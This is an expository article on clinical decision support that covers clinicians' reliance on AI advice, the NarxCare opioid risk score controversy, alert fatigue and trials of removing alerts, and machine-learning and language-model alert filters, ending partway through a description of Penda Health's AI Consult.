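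More recent studies show that clinicians sometimes ignore AI advice, and that they are sometimes right to. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, researchers tested advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, clinicians ignored many of the useful recommendations and reported losing confidence in the tool after poor ones. Once the advice became part of their daily work, they seem to have treated it much as other doctors treat alerts.

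A high acceptance rate is not by itself evidence of overreliance, just as a high override rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's opinion. When the two differed, clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis 79% of the time. Of the diagnoses they switched to, 96% were correct, compared with 32% of their final diagnoses when they rejected the AI's advice. After seeing the AI's opinion, clinicians corrected 384 mistakes and made 46 new ones.

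None of these studies gave the same doctors the same advice in both forms, so they can't show which difference matters most. An opioid overdose score shares features with both situations. Doctors can easily dismiss it because it concerns a patient they know and often arrives after they have made a decision. But they can't look up whether the prediction is right, and they may worry about ignoring it in case the patient later overdoses.

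### NarxCare

Among opioid scores, critics most often accuse the Overdose Risk Score in Bamboo Health's NarxCare of causing overreliance. The score runs from 0 to 999 and draws on prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are state databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, a study of knee replacement patients, describes the score's inputs as doses, overlapping prescriptions, and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies.

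NarxCare is widespread, though counts vary. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports it in 52 of the 54 American monitoring programmes. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) say that more than 20 states have integrated it statewide.

Critics say a high score leads doctors to refuse, reduce or stop opioids for patients in pain, and leads pharmacists to turn those patients away. A patient with a complicated illness may see several specialists and use several pharmacies, which can look like a search for drugs. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reported that the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, argued in a 2023 petition that NarxCare had "altered the practice of medicine" and denied patients treatment they might need.

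Bamboo's marketing material presents its NarxCare scores as "raising awareness" and not as a basis for clinical decisions, but its user guides recommend particular actions for particular score ranges, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The company's website also called NarxCare a "clinical decision support and analytics solution" that helps clinicians make "more informed prescribing decisions", according to *Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market* (Becker's Hospital Review). A doctor could easily take that as an invitation to use the score when prescribing.

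The company and its critics also disagree about what goes into the score. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, says Bamboo concedes that it gathers court records and histories of sexual trauma, among other sources. The company, then called Appriss, told the journalist Maia Szalavitz that the score uses only data from the state prescription databases. The California Society of Addiction Medicine (CSAM, 2022) highlighted her finding that this statement contradicted the company's marketing. Technical documents that Bamboo released in September 2023 support the statement, at least for the model they describe, because all the inputs that Wang and colleagues list from those documents come from prescriptions.

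### Whether the NarxCare score works

By 2023, three public studies had tested the overdose score on small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that it predicted opioid-related outcomes to some extent, about as well as simple checklists of warning signs. They found no study of whether using the score reduces overdoses or changes treatment. The veterans' health system, however, defined the purpose of its own risk score and tested its use in randomised evaluations. That score still predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white.

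Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the NarxCare model from the 2023 documents, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Bamboo had reported a precision of 75%, but the rebuilt models' precision ranged from 1% to 32%.

Wang and colleagues tested rebuilt models rather than the score itself. Bamboo trained its model to predict overdose deaths, whereas the rebuilt models predicted either treatment with addiction medicine or a diagnosis of an opioid-related problem. Wang and colleagues say their results don't show that NarxCare's scores are wrong. The gap might come from inputs or data processing that Bamboo hasn't disclosed, or from a flaw in how Bamboo tested its model.

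Comparison with Epic's opioid score gives another reason to doubt that 75% of high scores are right in practice. Bamboo developed its model on more than 5,000 people who had died of overdoses and 500,000 who hadn't. Its reported figures imply that the model identified roughly 57% of the deaths. If Bamboo calculated the 75% figure on that group, the model wrongly flagged only about one in 500 of those who hadn't died. Epic's score, which predicts a different outcome, wrongly flagged a higher proportion, about one in 280, and identified only 8% of events.

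Even if NarxCare performs that well, its precision would be lower among ordinary patients, because far fewer than 1% of them die of an overdose. If one in 1,000 died, the same model's precision would be about 23%. If more than 1% of the patients in Bamboo's test group died, the 75% figure is even less relevant to a doctor's own patients.

### The petition to the regulator

In April 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July because it was "not within the scope" of the petition process, according to Anson in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The rejection was procedural, so the FDA did not decide whether the software was safe.

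Wang and colleagues note that FDA guidance treats software that gives a risk score for a condition as a device that needs oversight, yet they say NarxCare still escapes review before sale. After the FDA issued guidance on decision support in 2022, Senator Bill Cassidy objected that the agency was trying to expand its authority without identifying a safety problem, according to *Hidden formulas, high stakes* (2025).

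### Documented harm and feared harm

The evidence that NarxCare has harmed patients is mostly individual accounts, such as those Szalavitz reported in *Wired* in 2021. According to McElfresh and colleagues, research shows that some clinicians use prescription-monitoring data as a reason to refuse treatment or even dismiss patients from their practice, but that research concerns the data in general, not NarxCare's score. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reports of patients losing pain treatment were mounting, citing commentaries and journalism, and did not estimate how often this happens.

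It is also hard to tell how much the score influenced any one refusal. A doctor who sees a high score can also see the list of prescriptions behind it, and might have refused because of that list, a clinic's policy or fear of an investigation. To measure the score's effect, researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors saw it with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

Other harms are plausible but unproven. Critics fear that patients who abruptly lose their opioids will turn to street drugs and overdose, and that the score is less accurate for some groups. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of how well it works in different groups. Nobody had shown that the score prevented overdoses, either.

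A doctor can do harm by reacting too drastically even to a perfectly calibrated score, so better accuracy wouldn't remove the main danger.

Critics have focused on high scores, but trusting a low one could be dangerous too. Someone who has never had a prescription for a controlled drug gets a score of 0. If the score uses only prescription data, as Bamboo says, that includes a person who uses street fentanyl every day.

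## Removing irrelevant alerts and tailoring the rest

The simplest way to deal with an irrelevant alert is to switch it off, but hospitals often leave such alerts running for years. In 2023, prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received 101,492 allergy alerts and overrode 98.9% of them (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

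### Why irrelevant alerts persist

Most hospitals license a drug database rather than write their own interaction rules. The company that supplies it serves many kinds of customers and has good reason to make it as complete as possible, because a customer may complain about a missing interaction after a patient is harmed, while an unnecessary entry has almost no consequences for the company.

Alert databases include some drug interactions on thin evidence. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, studied a hospital in Jeddah that used a commercial database. They point out that some interactions are theoretical, inferred from how drugs affect liver enzymes rather than from reports of harmed patients. More than a tenth of the hospital's most serious interaction alerts were for clopidogrel, which prevents blood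 clots, taken with a common type of stomach medicine. Studies have had conflicting results on whether this combination harms patients, and the risk may depend on which stomach medicine they take.

A sound database can still be unsuitable for a particular ward. In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) report that the Dutch national database began in outpatient care. Intensive care staff watch their patients' heart rhythm and blood results continuously, so they can safely use some drug combinations that would be risky at home.

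Software also produces irrelevant alerts when it lacks facts about the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Many of the alerts were false alarms because the software did not account for facts such as the patient's QT interval, or because it used too long a time window to determine whether two drugs overlapped. Almost half of the alerts were about combining two kinds of blood thinner, and some of those patients were probably switching from one to the other. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

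Errors in the drug data can also cause irrelevant alerts. In Jeddah, the software treated the saline used to dilute one antibiotic as part of the drug, so an allergy to that antibiotic could trigger an alert when the patient received a different antibiotic in saline.

Finally, often nobody is responsible for retiring an alert. A new alert usually has a sponsor, such as a committee responding to an accident, but the sponsor may have moved on by the time the alert stops being useful. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors on 35 kinds of alert. The second most disliked alert warned that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions with many drugs. Another described a drug as "powerful" but called for no action. The hospital removed both after the survey. Even a hospital that has built a replacement may hesitate to remove the original,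 as the Florida clinics did when they kept their older naloxone alert running beside the new one.

### The fear of being sued

Software companies and hospitals also worry about lawsuits. If a hospital hides a drug interaction warning and the combination injures a patient, the patient's lawyer can show that the database listed the danger and that somebody chose not to display it. Nobody sues over too many useless alerts, so keeping each one looks safe to the person deciding, even if all the alerts together make prescribing more dangerous.

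There are good replies to this argument. In an American negligence case, the patient must generally show that the care was unreasonable and that it caused the injury. A hospital that removed an alert after expert review and recorded its reasons has evidence that it acted reasonably. Causation would also be hard to prove if doctors override 99% of such alerts, because the alert would probably have made no difference.

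Keeping every alert has legal risks too. A lawyer suing a doctor can use the log to show that the doctor received a warning and continued. A patient could also argue that the hospital buried a vital warning among thousands of trivial ones, much as Wachter says happened in the UCSF overdose.

These replies make removing alerts easier to defend, but some risk remains. A jury would hear about one injured patient and not about the many others who benefited from fewer alerts. A list agreed by national experts should help, because a hospital could point to it instead of defending its own judgement alone. In December 2025, the US health department asked for comments on liability and other obstacles to using AI in clinical care, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy*.

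### What American developers must disclose

As of early December 2026, developers of certified electronic health records must give users basic facts about the decision support they supply, but this requirement is about to end. For a fixed rule, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these facts as including its source in the literature, its developer, its funder and its date. For a predictive tool, they also include its intended use, the uses it isn't meant for, and a description of the data used to train and test it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

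A new federal rule, HTI-5, removes the disclosure requirements and a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools on 28 December 2026. ONC, the agency responsible, cited developers' reports that most clinicians did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements. Some duties remain, including requirements about user feedback on rule-based support and any that the FDA imposes on a particular product. Beyond those, hospitals will have to rely largely on their contracts, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes.

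The change will probably have little effect on irrelevant alerts from fixed rules, because even before it, developers did not have to disclose how often a rule's alerts were relevant. It matters more for risk scores, because a hospital buying an overdose score may now have to negotiate for a description of the patients the developer trained it on.

### The trial in nine Dutch intensive care units

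The best test of showing only relevant alerts took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. To decide which drug interactions were relevant there, Bakker's team first selected candidates from the national database by severity and by how often they occurred in intensive care. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists then assessed them in two rounds, each with a questionnaire and a live meeting. An interaction counted as relevant if doctors should always avoid the combination or if it called for more monitoring than intensive care patients normally get.

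In *Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions*, the SIMPLIFY Study Group (2020) reports that the panel assessed 148 interactions and agreed on 139. The panel judged 53 of these irrelevant, which left 86. These judgments were expert opinion, not measurements of harm, but the panel included doctors from the participating hospitals, which may have made their colleagues more willing to trust the list.

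The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which all units start without the new alerts and switch to them one after another in random order. The researchers planned to switch one unit each month. In the third month, for example, two units would have the new alerts and seven would not. This design allowed the researchers to compare each unit with its own past and with units that had not yet switched. They chose it because five of the units already had interaction alerts, and they thought it would be unethical to take decision support away from doctors who were used to it.

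In a stepped-wedge trial, the months with the new alerts mostly come later, so if prescribing was already improving, some of that improvement can look like an effect of the alerts. Bakker and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem because the trial was short.

The trial included 9,887 adults admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. There were 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts, compared with 35.6 in the control group, a difference of 26%. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%).

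That result is good evidence of an improvement, but the improvement was smaller than the 20% fall the researchers had planned the trial to detect. A senior intensive care doctor on the team had considered a fall of that size large enough to matter.

### The four units without earlier alerts

The trial tested two changes. In the five units that already had interaction alerts, the new software switched off the ones the panel had judged irrelevant. In the other four, it introduced interaction alerts for the first time. The 12% figure averages over both changes.

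The average fall of 12% shows that a short list of alerts, introduced with some support, worked better than what these units had before, but it can't show that removing irrelevant alerts helped. If removing alerts did nothing in the first five units and all nine units counted equally, a fall of about 27% in the other four would produce the same average. That is large but not implausible, because earlier studies cited in the trial's protocol found that software reduced harmful interactions or related outcomes by 15% to 29%.

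The support given to each unit could also have contributed. Each unit received two reports comparing its use of risky combinations with that of the other units, then training when it switched to the new alerts. Because the training and the alerts began together, the trial can't separate their effects.

Receiving a high-risk drug combination also does not always lead to injury. Klopotowska, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse drug events caused by three high-risk drug-drug interactions*, studied 32,820 intensive care patients who received combinations that can cause bleeding, kidney injury or a lengthened QT interval. Software identified 1,141 patients who might have been harmed, and experts reviewed 237 of their charts and found an injury in 65%. If the reviewed charts were typical and the software missed nobody, about 2.3% of the exposed patients were injured. A 12% reduction would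 then prevent injury in roughly three of every 1,000 exposed patients.

Sparing three in 1,000 exposed patients an injury is still worthwhile if the alerts are little burden, since the experts considered three-quarters of the injuries preventable and about half serious or worse. But such a small effect makes it hard to explain why patients also spent less time in intensive care after the change, as Bakker (2023) reports in the thesis *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*. Only 19% of the injuries that Klopotowska and colleagues found had lengthened a patient's stay. On the same assumptions, preventing 12% of injuries would shorten the stay of about one exposed patient in 1,900. Better monitoring, which the thesis also reports, may have helped, but the shorter stays could easily have another cause.

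### Adding laboratory results to an alert

A hospital can add facts about the patient to alerts instead of removing them. Duke, Li and Dexter (2012) tested this in *Adherence to drug–drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients*, a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient doctors. The alerts concerned drug combinations that can raise potassium enough to disturb the heart. Half of the doctors got the usual alert, and the rest got the same alert with the patient's latest potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

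| Share of alerts that doctors followed | With laboratory results | Usual alert |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients (raised potassium or creatinine) | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| Other patients | 14.6% | 18.6% |

The extra facts did not make doctors more careful with high-risk patients, but doctors followed fewer alerts for the other patients, a statistically significant difference. This may have been a good result, because a doctor who sees that a patient's potassium is normal has a better reason to override the alert. Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling's 2022 review, *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, describes the trial as showing lower acceptance when alerts displayed dangerous potassium levels, but the significant fall was in patients without dangerous levels.

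Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013) reports that researchers checked the charts of the ten patients with the highest potassium whose doctors had prescribed the combination anyway. Four developed an excessive potassium level, and two of those needed hospital treatment. None of the ten patients with the lowest potassium developed an excessive level. The laboratory results were useful for judging risk, but displaying them did not get doctors to use them.

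### Why the two trials seem to disagree

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The difference between 15.3% and 16.8% had a p-value of 0.71, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. At the favourable end, doctors would have followed about 23% of alerts and prescribed anyway after 77%, compared with 83% for the usual alert. That would be a relative fall of almost 8% in risky prescriptions, within the 5% to 18% range of the Dutch trial. The trials measured slightly different outcomes, but their results are compatible with similar modest benefits.

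The trials also measured different things. Duke and colleagues recorded only whether the doctor prescribed the combination, so a doctor who prescribed it and ordered a blood test for the following week counted as ignoring the alert, even though that can be a sensible way to manage the risk. The Dutch team measured how often combinations were given, and looked at monitoring separately. Undetected monitoring might explain some of the apparent failure in the American trial, but the two hospitalizations suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

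Another explanation is that doctors no longer read the alerts, so they missed the added results. Adding the results did not reduce the number of alerts or change their appearance much. Horn and Hansten, the pharmacy professors who discussed the trial in Pharmacy Times, suggest that a more urgent warning for high-risk patients might have worked better.

*Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions*, a Belgian before-and-after study, supports this explanation because it covered the same kind of interaction but used patient data to decide which alerts to show. At first, every combination that raised potassium triggered the most severe warning. Afterwards, depending on the patient, the software showed that warning, advised monitoring, or showed the doctor nothing. The number of alerts fell by 92.8%, and doctors accepted a larger share of those that remained.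 The number of patients who developed high potassium did not change significantly.

If a hospital removes alerts that doctors always override, the acceptance rate rises even if nobody behaves differently, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors pay more attention. In one study that Bittmann and colleagues reviewed, a hospital hid interaction alerts of intermediate severity. Alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Doctors therefore accepted about 400 alerts beforehand and about 170 afterward. If the two periods were equally long, doctors made about 230 fewer changes in response to alerts. Some of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but others may have protected patients.

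Another possible explanation is that four of the Dutch units had no alerts before the trial. All of the American doctors had alerts, so that trial could only measure the benefit of better ones, while the Dutch trial also measured the benefit of having alerts at all.

None of these explanations can be ruled out. Using patient data to hide irrelevant alerts seems more promising than displaying the data in every alert, mainly because it saves doctors time even if their prescribing stays the same. A trial that removed alerts from randomly chosen units that already had them, and changed nothing else, would be a much better test.

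### How to choose which alerts to remove

Override rates are a good way to find candidates for removal but a poor way to choose among them. Prescribers at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of alerts about reactions that weren't life-threatening, such as itching, and 98.5% of alerts about reactions that could be, such as anaphylaxis. A hospital that removed every alert with an override rate above 98% would remove both kinds, and filters that learn from past overrides could do the same.

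The reasons prescribers gave were not much more informative. The most common, chosen for 43% of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which is an odd response to an allergy alert. Doctors told the researchers informally that they often expected false alarms and picked a meaningless reason. Only 469 overrides had the reason "Allergy information not correct". Those are worth following up, because correcting the patient's allergy list removes the cause of the alert.

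Reviewing comments together with the rules behind them can be more productive. In Jeddah, Naeem and colleagues looked at the most serious alerts that staff most often overrode. They proposed changing 14 rules and switching off four, which they estimated would eliminate about 32% of the alerts they studied. One of their suggestions would help the knee patient with codeine on her allergy list by limiting opioid allergy alerts to exact matches. An old reaction to codeine would then no longer set off an alert about oxycodone.

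Masud and colleagues found that only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. Patient histories showed that in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was on record. The researchers conclude that the hospital might be able to safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts.

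The lower figure is much easier to defend. If a patient took a drug only before the allergy appeared in the record, that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove the patient tolerated the drug, because the study checked only whether patients received it, not how they reacted. The hospital has not tested the idea by switching off any alerts, so the 52% is only an estimate of how many it might remove.

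### Silent testing, removal and watching for harm

*Silent testing* means running an alert without showing it to clinicians, to measure how it would behave. The Alabama hospital could use it to try a rule that hides an allergy alert if the patient has received the same drug since the allergy was recorded and had no reaction. Doctors would still see the old alerts while the software logged which ones the new rule would have hidden. At 2023 levels, that would be up to 145 alerts a day.

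Pharmacists and doctors could then check a sample of the hidden alerts against the patients' charts. A small sample is enough to find common faults, such as a rule that misreads a cancelled dose as one the patient took, but it can't rule out rare harms. If reviewers found no harm in 300 charts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or more than 500 of the roughly 53,000 alerts hidden each year. It would be sensible, at least at first, to keep every alert about a possibly life-threatening reaction. These alerts made up only about 8% of the total.

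Silent testing can't show what doctors will do without the old alerts, because they still see those alerts during the test. A doctor who never clicks "cancel" may still have read a warning and watched the patient more closely. The hospital can find out whether an alert has this effect only by removing it.

Removal is safer if the hospital can reverse it quickly and compare wards that still have the alert with wards that don't. Switching the alert off in a few randomly chosen wards each month would let the hospital run its own small stepped-wedge trial. The Dutch units also had a pilot month when they could request small changes to the list. A pilot like this lets doctors object before a mistake becomes routine. Each decision should have someone responsible for it, a written reason and a review date.

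After an alert is removed, its rule can keep running silently. Each time the rule would have produced an alert, the software can check for signs of harm, such as an abnormal blood result or an order for adrenaline soon after the drug. Klopotowska and colleagues used this kind of search to narrow tens of thousands of patients to 1,141, and most of the charts they reviewed from that group contained a real injury. Relying on staff to report incidents would probably miss many of these injuries, because a doctor who never saw a warning has less reason to connect the injury with the prescription.

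## Using machine learning and language models to select alerts

Reviewing alerts by hand takes experts a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate some of the work. Some systems predict which alerts prescribers will override, so the hospital can hide them. Others detect prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. In Kenya, clinics have used a language model to check the notes from each visit and determine whether to show a warning.

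These systems can do well on old records without changing what doctors prescribe, and they can change prescriptions without making patients any healthier.

### Predicting overrides at Vanderbilt

A filter that predicts overrides learns from the hospital's log of past alerts. For each one, it uses the clinician's response and the information available to the software at the time, such as the patient's diagnoses, the ward and the clinician's job. It then estimates the chance that a clinician will accept each new alert, and the hospital hides alerts whose estimate is below a cut-off.

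Machine-learning filters can look very good on past alerts. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model by the same team that could have hidden 54.1% of the medication alerts in a test. Clinicians had accepted only 430 of the 294,871 alerts it would have hidden. But its predictions came without explanations, and the model was hard to combine with rule-based alert software.

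In a 2024 study, researchers turned patterns in an alert log into rules that people could check, such as not showing a breast cancer screening alert for hospice patients. They used almost 3 million alerts of 139 kinds from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2019 and 2020. Clinicians had accepted 12.3% of these alerts. The best model had a c-statistic of 0.919, and the process produced 1,727 suggestions for the researchers to evaluate.

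A suggestion counted as helpful if it at least partly matched a change the hospital had already made (76 suggestions) or if clinicians interviewed for the study considered it correct (another 20). The 96 helpful suggestions would have eliminated 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total.

The 9.3% reduction is an estimate from old records, and the study didn't measure any effect on prescribing or patients. Two prompts account for 92% of the reduction. One was for confirming that a patient in transit had reached their bed, and the other was for an incomplete review of a new patient's home medicines. The reduction in drug warnings was much smaller. For example, hiding a warning about painkillers in pregnancy is sensible on the postpartum ward, because the patients there have already given birth, but the helpful suggestions for that warning would have removed only 462 alerts in two years.

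Some of the suggestions were dangerous. One was to hide an alert about suicidal patients from clinicians in a behavioural health department, who rarely accepted it. A clinician the researchers consulted replied that the department did not affect whether the alert was appropriate, and that the low acceptance might be a reason to retrain the staff.

Another suggestion was to stop showing an alert about offering naloxone when a clinician refills a prescription for a patient at risk of an opioid overdose. The hospital's committee was divided and kept the alert because of a Tennessee law on naloxone. Clinicians may have ignored it at refills because the patient wasn't there, or because they wrongly assumed that someone who had taken opioids for years was safe. The log doesn't show which reason applied, but the 9.3% estimate still counts 8,998 appearances of this alert as avoidable.

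The Vanderbilt group has also tried using language models to help the people who maintain alerts. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, they asked ChatGPT to suggest improvements to alert rules. In *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), they used a language model to summarise the comments clinicians type when they override alerts. These comments may explain an override better than a click does, but only when clinicians write them.

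### What a filter trained on overrides can hide

The main objection to these filters is that an override may be a mistake, so a filter trained on overrides can learn to hide useful warnings. Suppose a hospital shows 10,000 alerts, with these invented results:

| | Prescriber follows the alert | Prescriber overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Useful alert | 400 | 600 |
| Useless alert | 100 | 8,900 |

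A filter that predicted overrides perfectly would show 500 alerts and hide 9,500, including 600 of the 1,000 useful ones. The share of displayed alerts that are useful would rise from 10% to 80%, and prescribers would accept every alert they saw. Checking the filter against the log would show no mistakes, because prescribers had overridden the 600 useful alerts it hid.

Hiding those 600 alerts would do no immediate harm, because prescribers would have overridden them anyway, and it would save prescribers a lot of time. But the filter can't directly improve prescribing, because it shows only the alerts that prescribers already follow. If prescribers missed the other 600 because they had too many alerts, they might have read them once there were fewer to get through, but the filter has removed them.

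The hospital could instead train a filter on expert reviewers' judgements of which alerts were useful. Suppose this filter hides 8,000 of the 9,000 useless alerts and 50 of the 1,000 useful ones. Prescribers would see 1,950 alerts, of which 49% would be useful. If seeing fewer alerts led them to follow 60% of the useful ones they saw instead of 40%, they would act on 570 useful alerts, compared with 400 before. However, experts would have to review many charts, and they don't always agree.

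A filter trained only on whether clinicians overrode alerts would count every override as evidence that the alert was useless, even when the override was wrong. At the teaching hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet. Nearly all of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were right, but most of the overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were wrong.

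### Treating overrides as disagreement

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from overrides without assuming that they all mean the same thing. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the method treats the choice as evidence that the clinician prefers the alternative to the recommended action. AI companies train chatbots on similar comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers.

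The proposal divides overrides into five types, each with a different lesson for the system:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something that isn't in the record | Collect more facts about patients |
| Judgement | Has the same facts but disagrees | Change its recommendations |
| Workflow | Agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Leave the override out of the training data |
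| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | Take the local rule into account |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | Keep the recommendation and support the clinician |

Their main example is a drug for heart failure that many primary care clinicians have never started a patient on. If 35 out of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they are unsure how to carry it out, a simple system will conclude that the drug is a bad choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. To prevent it, they give each response a weight that depends on the clinician's estimated skill in that area of medicine, κ, which runs from 0 to 1:

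weight = β₀ + β₁κ

Suppose the 35 clinicians who override have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9, β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 0.9. The overrides then have a total weight of 9.8 and the acceptances 13.7, so the system keeps recommending the drug. If β₀ is 0.3 and β₁ is 0.7, the totals are 15.4 and 14.0, and the system wrongly stops recommending it. The correction therefore works only if somebody chooses good values for β₀ and β₁.

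The proposal has no category for alert fatigue. Overriding an alert for lack of time counts as a workflow override, which the system should discard. But clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer the type from patterns in their behaviour. The weight also reflects a clinician's general skill rather than their attention at that moment, so an experienced doctor who closes an alert unread at the end of a long shift would have as much influence as one who had studied it.

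The method is also partly circular. It infers clinicians' skill from how well their choices fit the system's current estimate of the best treatment, so a skilled clinician who is right when the system is wrong may look unskilled. Singh and colleagues propose checking what the system has learned against patients' outcomes. That would help, but they acknowledge that it's hard to tell whether a patient did badly because of the override or because the patient was sicker to begin with.

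They also warn that a system can't correct itself once it stops showing a recommendation, because clinicians no longer respond to that recommendation. They propose still showing some of these recommendations occasionally. A hospital that filters drug alerts could likewise show a small random sample of the hidden ones.

The paper contains no data, and the researchers say they are still testing its predictions. They designed the method for long-term conditions, where the same clinicians make similar decisions about the same patients for months. It may be much less suitable for a single warning about oxycodone after knee surgery.

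### Flagging unusual prescriptions

MedAware, a commercial system from Israel, uses *anomaly detection* and doesn't need a log of overrides. According to *Better medicine through machine learning*, the software learns from past records which prescriptions are likely for which patients. When a doctor enters a new order, it estimates how probable that order is for the patient and shows an alert if the probability is very small.

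Software that flags unusual prescriptions should work well for slips, such as picking the wrong drug from a menu or entering ten times the intended dose. It ought to catch orders like the 39-fold antibiotic overdose at UCSF. But it can also flag a prescription that is right for an unusual patient, or miss a mistake that is common. If a hospital's doctors often prescribe oxycodone with lorazepam, the software will treat the combination as normal, however dangerous it is.

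Several studies have found MedAware's alerts fairly accurate. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (Schiff, Volk and colleagues, 2017) applied MedAware to five years of records from 747,985 patients. About three-quarters of the alerts checked were valid according to the patients' charts, and three-quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful, or about 56% of all the alerts checked.

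*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) tested the system on outpatient records from 2009 to 2013 at two academic medical centres. The system produced 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have produced. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of 300 alerts to be clinically valid. The study estimated that the alerts could have saved more than $60 each by preventing injuries. But no doctor saw the alerts at the time, so this estimate assumes that doctors would have acted on them.

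In a 2019 study of a hospital ward in Israel, doctors saw the system's alerts as part of their work. The system flagged 282 of 78,017 prescriptions (0.4%), according to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, and doctors changed or stopped more than four in ten of these. Doctors act on most alerts much less often, although a pharmacist or nurse might have caught some of the errors anyway. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, says the study covered a restricted group of patients at a single centre, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

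*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports the most impressive comparison, from Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and its alerts were five times more relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably per alert. If so, the older rules still led to about 12 times as many changes in total, because they produced so many more alerts. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, but a hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware could lose many useful ones.

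Combining rules with machine learning might therefore work better than using either alone. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) developed a combined system to help review prescriptions (*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*).

It isn't always clear who paid for the MedAware evaluations. The 2020 study's abstract says only that it had support from outside the US government. MedAware's chief executive, Gidi Stein, presented Sheba's experience as proof that the platform can "drastically improve patient safety and outcomes". The evaluations support the claim that its alerts are often relevant and that doctors sometimes act on them, but they don't show that fewer patients were harmed.

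### A language model that checks each visit

AI Consult covers much more than prescriptions. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

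The new version runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model. Its instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- *Green* means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- *Yellow* means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore.
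- *Red* means a possible danger and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge.

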